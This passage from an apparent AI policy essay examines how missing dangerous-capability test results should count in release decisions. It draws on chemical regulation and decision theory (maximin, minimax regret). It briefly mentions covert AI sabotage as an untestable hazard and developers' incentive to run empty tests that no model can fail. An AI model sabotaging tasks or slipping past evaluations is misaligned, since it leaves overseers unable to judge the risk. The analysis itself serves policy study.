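Supporters of the fail rule start from the burden of proof:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a risk must show that the risk is acceptable.
2. A developer with an untested hazard has not shown this.
3. The developer can run the test.
4. Therefore, the gap should count as a fail until it does.

Safety cases already put the burden of proof on the developer, but that doesn't determine how strong the proof must be. Delay also harms people who didn't agree to it, such as patients who would have benefited from faster medical research.

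A developer that hasn't tested a model for a risk can still offer relevant evidence about that risk. OpenAI's argument about nuclear weapons, for example, relies on the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

Most of the disagreement concerns whether the developer can run the test. In the invented grid, the developer can run a test for chemical weapons, but no valid test exists for covert sabotage, so the fail rule would restrict the model until someone develops one.

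Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence and would stop work on a high-risk system unless outside experts judge that the assumptions behind its tests hold "with very high probability". They think developers may be able to justify those assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators can study what malicious people would do and can have better access to the model than the public. For AI systems that act on their own, they say it is unclear how anyone could justify the assumption that testers have drawn out the system's full abilities.

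Applied strictly, their rule would therefore halt at least some frontier development now. That may be the right policy if the hazard is grave enough, but it needs an argument for a pause, because developers can't always escape the restriction by testing.

### The case for an estimate

The argument for filling the gap with an estimated risk is about information:

1. Most gaps come with some relevant information, such as a similar model's score or the reason the result is missing.
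2. The pass and fail rules give the same answer whatever that information is.
3. Decisions are better when they take account of all the relevant information.
4. Therefore, someone should use it to estimate the risk.

Suppose two models have no chemistry results. One solved 12 of 100 biology tasks and the other solved 48, just below the threshold. Both models would be released if the gap counted as a pass and restricted if it counted as a fail, though the second is clearly the greater worry. An estimate of the risk can be higher for the second model.

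Using more information is better for one honest person making one decision, but it is less clearly better as a rule for companies, which can choose what information to supply. Courts exclude some relevant evidence partly because it would mislead the people weighing it. A developer that makes its own estimate can choose the most favorable comparison, and as Dominitz and Manski point out, the result of any imputation depends critically on its assumptions.

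A middle estimate isn't neutral either, because giving equal weight to overestimating and underestimating a danger is itself a value judgement. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Research Council review of the US Environmental Protection Agency's methods, argues that every default assumption involves a value judgement about which of these errors to risk.

### Incentives to test

The rule also affects which tests developers run. Suppose full release is worth 10 to a developer, restricted release is worth 4, and a test costs 0.5. A good result allows full release, and a bad one leads to restricted release. The developer bears none of the harm if something goes wrong.

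Let b be the developer's private estimate of the chance of a bad result. If there is no result, the regulator assumes that the chance is r and imposes restrictions in proportion, which cost the developer 6r. The developer can then expect 10 − 6r without a test and 10 − 6b − 0.5 with one, so its gain from testing is:

6(r − b) − 0.5

The pass rule sets r to 0, the fail rule sets it to 1, and the imputation rule could set it to the average for all models, which is 0.3 here.

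| Developer's estimate of a bad result | Gain from testing: pass rule | Gain from testing: average imputed | Gain from testing: fail rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.1 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 50% | −3.5 | −1.7 | 2.5 |
| 90% | −5.9 | −4.1 | 0.1 |

Under the pass rule, testing cannot improve a developer's assessment, and the developers with the most reason to worry about their results have the most to lose from it. Some would still test to protect their reputation or to learn about their own model. If the regulator instead assumes average risk when a result is missing, only developers who expect a clearly better result will test. A regulator that notices this should raise its risk estimate for developers that report no result, as in the disclosure models, which brings it closer to the fail rule.

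Under the fail rule, even a developer that is 90% sure of a bad result gains slightly from testing, and a free test could never make any developer worse off. But an empty test, one that no model can do badly on, is worth 5.5 to every developer. That is 5.4 more than a real test is worth to the developer that is 90% sure of a bad result. Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities suggests that the temptation to use empty tests is real.

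A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the test itself. It could also require proof that the test works, such as a bad result from a model deliberately trained to have the dangerous ability.

A pessimistic estimate keeps much of the incentive to test without treating every gap as certain danger. If r is 0.8, testing is worthwhile for every developer that puts the chance of a bad result below about 72%. This works only if restrictions can vary with the estimate. If the regulator can only release or restrict a model, imputing the average has the same effect as the pass rule when the average is below the threshold and as the fail rule when it is above.

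### Screening hazards first

Supporters of the fail rule can answer the complaint that hazards are endless by applying the rule only to hazards flagged in an initial screening. Screeners could check whether the hazard would be severe, whether there is a plausible route to it, and whether the model's general abilities are close to what it requires. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 hazards, and each takes one working day to screen and 60 to test fully. Testing every hazard would take 60,000 working days. If the screening flags 20 hazards, screening all 1,000 and testing those 20 would take 2,200.

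A missing test result still counts as a pass if the hazard has been screened out, so a developer who was tempted to skip the test is now tempted to screen out the hazard instead. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this for four risks by naming them in advance. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds only for measurable risks, which screens out the hazards with the weakest evidence. Low severity or low plausibility is a better reason to leave a hazard out.

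Screening doesn't resolve the case of a severe, plausible hazard that nobody can test. In that case, the fail rule could require a restriction short of a halt, such as limiting the model to vetted users, and the developer could lift it by providing other evidence.

### How regulators treat untested chemicals

Chemical regulators have had to choose among the same rules for decades. The National Academy of Sciences found that the EPA in effect applied the pass rule to many untested chemicals. With few exceptions, the agency treated a chemical that had no adequate cancer studies in people or animals as posing no cancer risk worth regulating. Assessments of polluted sites then relied on a short list of well-studied chemicals, and the others did not affect the decision. The vast majority of chemicals in production lacked at least one standard measure of toxicity.

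This also made it hard to compare chemicals. A factory that replaced a solvent of known, small risk with an untested one could appear to have made its process safer. Similarly, a customer choosing between an AI model with mediocre safety scores and one with none may wrongly prefer the second.

The agency was much more cautious about partial gaps. To set a safe dose, it takes a dose that had little or no effect in a study, usually of animals, and divides it by an uncertainty factor, often 10, for each weakness in the evidence. If a daily dose of 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did no harm and the combined factor is 3,000, the safe dose is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. But if the combined factor would have to exceed 3,000, the EPA sets no safe dose. One more missing study can therefore leave a chemical with no official safe dose instead of a very strict one.

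Congress had tried a more cautious approach for pesticides. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children and to allow for incomplete data, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. Like the fail rule, it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. But the pesticide can stay on sale with a lower permitted exposure, so in effect the Act fills the gap in the data with a pessimistic estimate of the risk.

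The EPA has applied the margin much less often than the wording suggests. According to *Pesticides and environmental injustice in the USA*, the agency's early guidance was to err on the side of applying it when the science was uncertain. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) reviewed 59 assessments from 2011 to 2019. Of the 12 organophosphates, a group of insecticides, all had the tenfold margin except chlorpyrifos, for which the EPA reversed its decision in 2017. For other pesticides, the EPA added an extra margin of any size in only five of 41 assessments of long-term exposure through food. Naidenko also cites a government audit that found the full tenfold margin in 22% of decisions between 1996 and 2012.

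Naidenko, who works for an advocacy organisation, the Environmental Working Group, considers this a missed opportunity to protect children. The percentages alone don't prove that, because a well-designed rule would also produce many waivers if the threat of a stricter limit led manufacturers to supply good data. One case does look like weak enforcement. In 1998, EPA scientists recommended the tenfold margin for short-term exposure to the fungicide tebuconazole. Ten years later, the agency reduced it to threefold based on an unpublished analysis.

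Organophosphate use in the United States fell by 70% between 2000 and 2012, after the act led to restrictions on some of these chemicals. The decline can't be credited to the margin for missing data alone.

The clearest fail rule is Article 5 of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, which has been in force since 2007. The article is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it, with information about its hazards, before selling it in the EU. Larger quantities require more information. The tonnage limit is a way of screening substances by quantity rather than by how dangerous they are.

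Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, so the rule has produced a great deal of information, but with the expected quality problem. When a company registers a substance, the European Chemicals Agency checks whether the file is complete, but not whether the data are adequate. In later, more detailed checks, the agency has often found that required information was missing. It selects many of those files because it suspects a problem, so they don't show how common the problem is overall. REACH also lets companies replace some tests with estimates from similar substances if they can justify the comparison, so even a rule called "no data, no market" relies partly on imputation.

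### Estimating the toxicity of untested chemicals

The National Academy of Sciences wanted the EPA to replace its unstated rule that untested chemicals pass with explicit estimates. An assessor would start with the full range of toxicity among tested chemicals, including some probability that the untested one is harmless. Its chemical structure, results from short-term tests and data on closely related chemicals would then narrow the range.

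The committee warned that scientists may have chosen chemicals for long-term testing because those chemicals already looked suspicious. If so, an estimate based on them would be too high for the chemicals not chosen. The committee expected a full system to take 10 to 20 years and thought enough data existed to start with cancer and a few other effects.

The EPA does use explicit estimates for more routine gaps. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that the agency has published the values it assumes when reviewing new chemicals, for example when it doesn't know what containers a company will use or how much residue will remain in its equipment. These quantities vary within familiar limits, so it is much easier to choose a default for them than for an unfamiliar kind of toxicity or a new ability in an AI model.

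Regulators can check whether a penalty for missing data is about right. TERA (2005), a report on a meeting of experts, describes an analysis that compared the doses found to be harmless in five types of study. If the missing type of study rarely gives a harmless dose less than a third of the known one, a threefold penalty is usually enough. An AI regulator could run a similar check by hiding known scores, as in the tests of BenchPress, predicting them from the remaining scores, and measuring how much worse the actual scores were than predicted.

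Toxicologists have also argued about how firmly to hold to a cautious assumption. *Default and Inference Options* (Wilson, 1998) describes a profession divided between those who want protective defaults that only substantial evidence can displace and those who want defaults based on scientific consensus. Two appendices to a 1994 National Academies report present opposing views. In one, Finkel argues for "plausible conservatism", which leans towards protecting health when the science is uncertain. In the other, McClellan and North say that arguing over cautious assumptions is a poor substitute for research that would make them unnecessary.

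In 2009, the National Academy of Sciences recommended keeping a default until an alternative is "clearly superior", and publishing the criteria for judging that. This is a sensible model for AI frameworks, because published criteria give developers a reason to collect the evidence that would lift a restriction and make it harder for the regulator to waive the restriction under pressure. Better data can also justify a modest relaxation when some doubt remains. For boron, they allowed the EPA to reduce the uncertainty factor from 100 to 66.

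### A release decision under three criteria

If the estimate is a range, someone still has to decide what to do. Suppose releasing a model has a benefit of 10 but carries a probability p of a disaster that does harm of 200. The expected value of release is 10 − 200p. A restricted release has a benefit of 4 and no risk of the disaster, so the two options are equally good when p is 0.03.

If the safety case shows only that p lies between 0 and 0.04, release could yield anything from 10 down to 2. Decision theorists have proposed several criteria for such cases. *Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best option for the true p. A simpler approach is to act as if p were at the midpoint of its range.

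| Criterion | If p is between 0 and 0.04 | If p is between 0 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | Release 2, restrict 4: restrict | Release −10, restrict 4: restrict |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | Release 2, restrict 6: release | Release 14, restrict 6: restrict |
| Midpoint (expected payoff) | Release 6, restrict 4: release | Release 0, restrict 4: restrict |

In the narrower range, releasing the model is a mistake if p is 0.04, but it loses only 2 compared with restricting. Restricting a harmless model loses 6 compared with releasing it. Minimax regret therefore favours release, while maximin does not count the lost 6. In the wider range, a mistaken release could lose 14, and all three criteria favour restriction.

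Minimax regret and the midpoint agree in both columns, and in this problem they always will. Let L and U be the lower and upper limits on p, with 0.03 between them. The largest regret is 200U − 6 for release and 6 − 200L for restriction. Release is better if:

200U − 6 < 6 − 200L, or (L + U)/2 < 0.03

This is the same as the condition that the midpoint is below 0.03, so the agreement between the two criteria is no extra evidence for releasing the model. If nobody can defend any limit on p, it can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and all three criteria lead to restriction, as the fail rule does.

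The developer may also be able to release the full model to some users and the restricted one to others. Manski gives a formula for the split that minimises the maximum regret. When p is between 0 and 0.04, the restricted share is the largest regret from release divided by the sum of the two largest regrets:

2 / (2 + 6) = 25%

The largest regret is then 1.5, compared with 2 for releasing the full model to everyone. For the wider range, the restricted share is 14/20, or 70%, and the largest regret falls from 6 to 4.2. Splitting access this way resembles the staged releases some developers already use. It works only if the risk falls in proportion to the number of users, and a determined attacker may get into the group with full access. It also can't be done with a model whose weights are published, because anyone can download them.

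### Manski's case for deciding with a range

Manski argues that someone facing several possible truths doesn't have to accept one and reject the others. The pass rule, the fail rule and a single-number estimate all require choosing one. Under Manski's approach, the decision-maker considers the whole range, discards any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and chooses among the rest using a criterion such as minimax regret. A regulator can restrict a model on this basis without claiming that it is dangerous.

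Manski also thinks regret is a better guide than a conventional significance test, which fixes the probability of one type of error, usually at 5%, and ignores the size of the loss from each error. When a decision is based on a sample, the regret is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss. In the example, a 10% chance of restricting a harmless model has a regret of 0.6. A 10% chance of releasing a model with a p of 0.04 has a regret of 0.2, and if p is 0.1, the regret is 1.4. A developer that reports only its confidence that a model is below a threshold leaves out the loss if it is wrong.

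In this method, society decides how much it values each outcome (the 10, 4 and 200 in the example), and researchers work out which levels of risk are consistent with the evidence (the range for p). But an AI developer often decides both, and the values can matter as much as the evidence. If the loss from the disaster is set at 400 instead of 200, the two options are equally good at a p of 0.015, and both minimax regret and the midpoint of 0.02 favour restriction.

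Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy, where there are dozens of models and no agreed way to pick the best. They treated each credible model as possibly correct instead of averaging the forecasts. AI regulators could treat competing accounts of a missing result the same way.

### What the missing test is worth

A decision-maker can often do better by running the test than by choosing a criterion. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.04. Without a test, release is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 6. With a perfect test, the decision-maker would release if p is 0, for a payoff of 10, and restrict if p is 0.04, for a payoff of 4. The expected payoff is then 7, which is 1 more than without the test. If each unit is $10 million, the test is worth running if it costs less than $10 million.

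Real tests make mistakes. If the test gives the right answer 80% of the time in both cases, the expected payoff with it is:

½ × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4) + ½ × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2) = 6.2

The test is now worth 0.2, a fifth as much as a perfect one. The value rises with the stakes. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, a perfect test is worth 3 and the 80% test is worth 1. Even an accurate test is worth nothing if its result couldn't change the decision.

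The criteria disagree about the value of a perfect test even more than they do about release:

| Criterion | Highest price for a perfect test, p from 0 to 0.04 | Highest price for a perfect test, p from 0 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, without splitting users | 2 | 6 |
| Expected payoff, both ends equally likely | 1 | 3 |

A regulator using maximin would never pay for the test. Restriction already guarantees 4, and in the worst case the test also leads to restriction, so the money is wasted. A regulator that always assumes the worst therefore has no reason of its own to fund research into the gap, though the developer does, because a good result would let it release the model. The fail rule leads to testing only if the developer, or someone else who gains from a good result, can pay for it.

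An unregulated developer may place no value on the test for a different reason. Suppose it receives all the benefits of release but bears only a tenth of the cost of a disaster. Its expected payoff from release is then 10 − 20p, which is 8 even if p is 0.1. It would release the model whatever the result, although the test could be worth as much as 3 to society. This is an argument for a regulator to require the test or charge the developer for the risk it imposes.

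### Objections to the decision criteria

Maximin is usually criticised as too pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski trace this criticism to a 1951 review by the statistician Leonard Savage, which suggested minimax regret instead. If p is between 0 and 0.031, release yields at least 3.8, but following maximin still means taking the certain 4, which gives up a possible gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. Pessimism is easier to defend for a catastrophe that no later benefit could make up for. But if the payoffs already reflect how bad that catastrophe would be, the other criteria will often favour caution too.

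A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer could instead spend its money on a defence programme that yields 9 if p is 0.04 and nothing if p is 0. The largest regret is now 7 for release, 6 for restriction and 10 for the defence programme. The decision therefore switches from release to restriction, although neither option's payoff has changed. Anyone who decides which options to consider can thus influence the result.

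A Bayesian would also question whether minimax regret avoids the subjective probabilities that Dominitz and Manski distrust. In the simple release decision, it gives the same answer as treating the two ends of the range as equally likely. Its defenders act as though they believe those odds, even if they don't claim to.

The decision also depends heavily on who sets the range. With a lower limit of 0, minimax regret leads to release if the upper limit is 0.059 and to restriction if it is 0.061. Dominitz and Manski warn against both false certainty, which makes the range too narrow, and what they call nihilism, which makes it too wide by ignoring credible information. They admit that asking for a "credible" range leaves open what "credible" means. For an untested hazard, people who disagree about release will usually disagree about the range as well, but they can at least use the criteria to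 identify which number they disagree about.

Manski also acknowledges that when no option is best across the whole range, a criterion can show only that a choice is reasonable, and another reasonable person may choose differently. He adds that the theory assumes the decision-maker has listed every possibility. It can therefore be applied to an untested chemical-weapon hazard, but not to a hazard that nobody has thought of.
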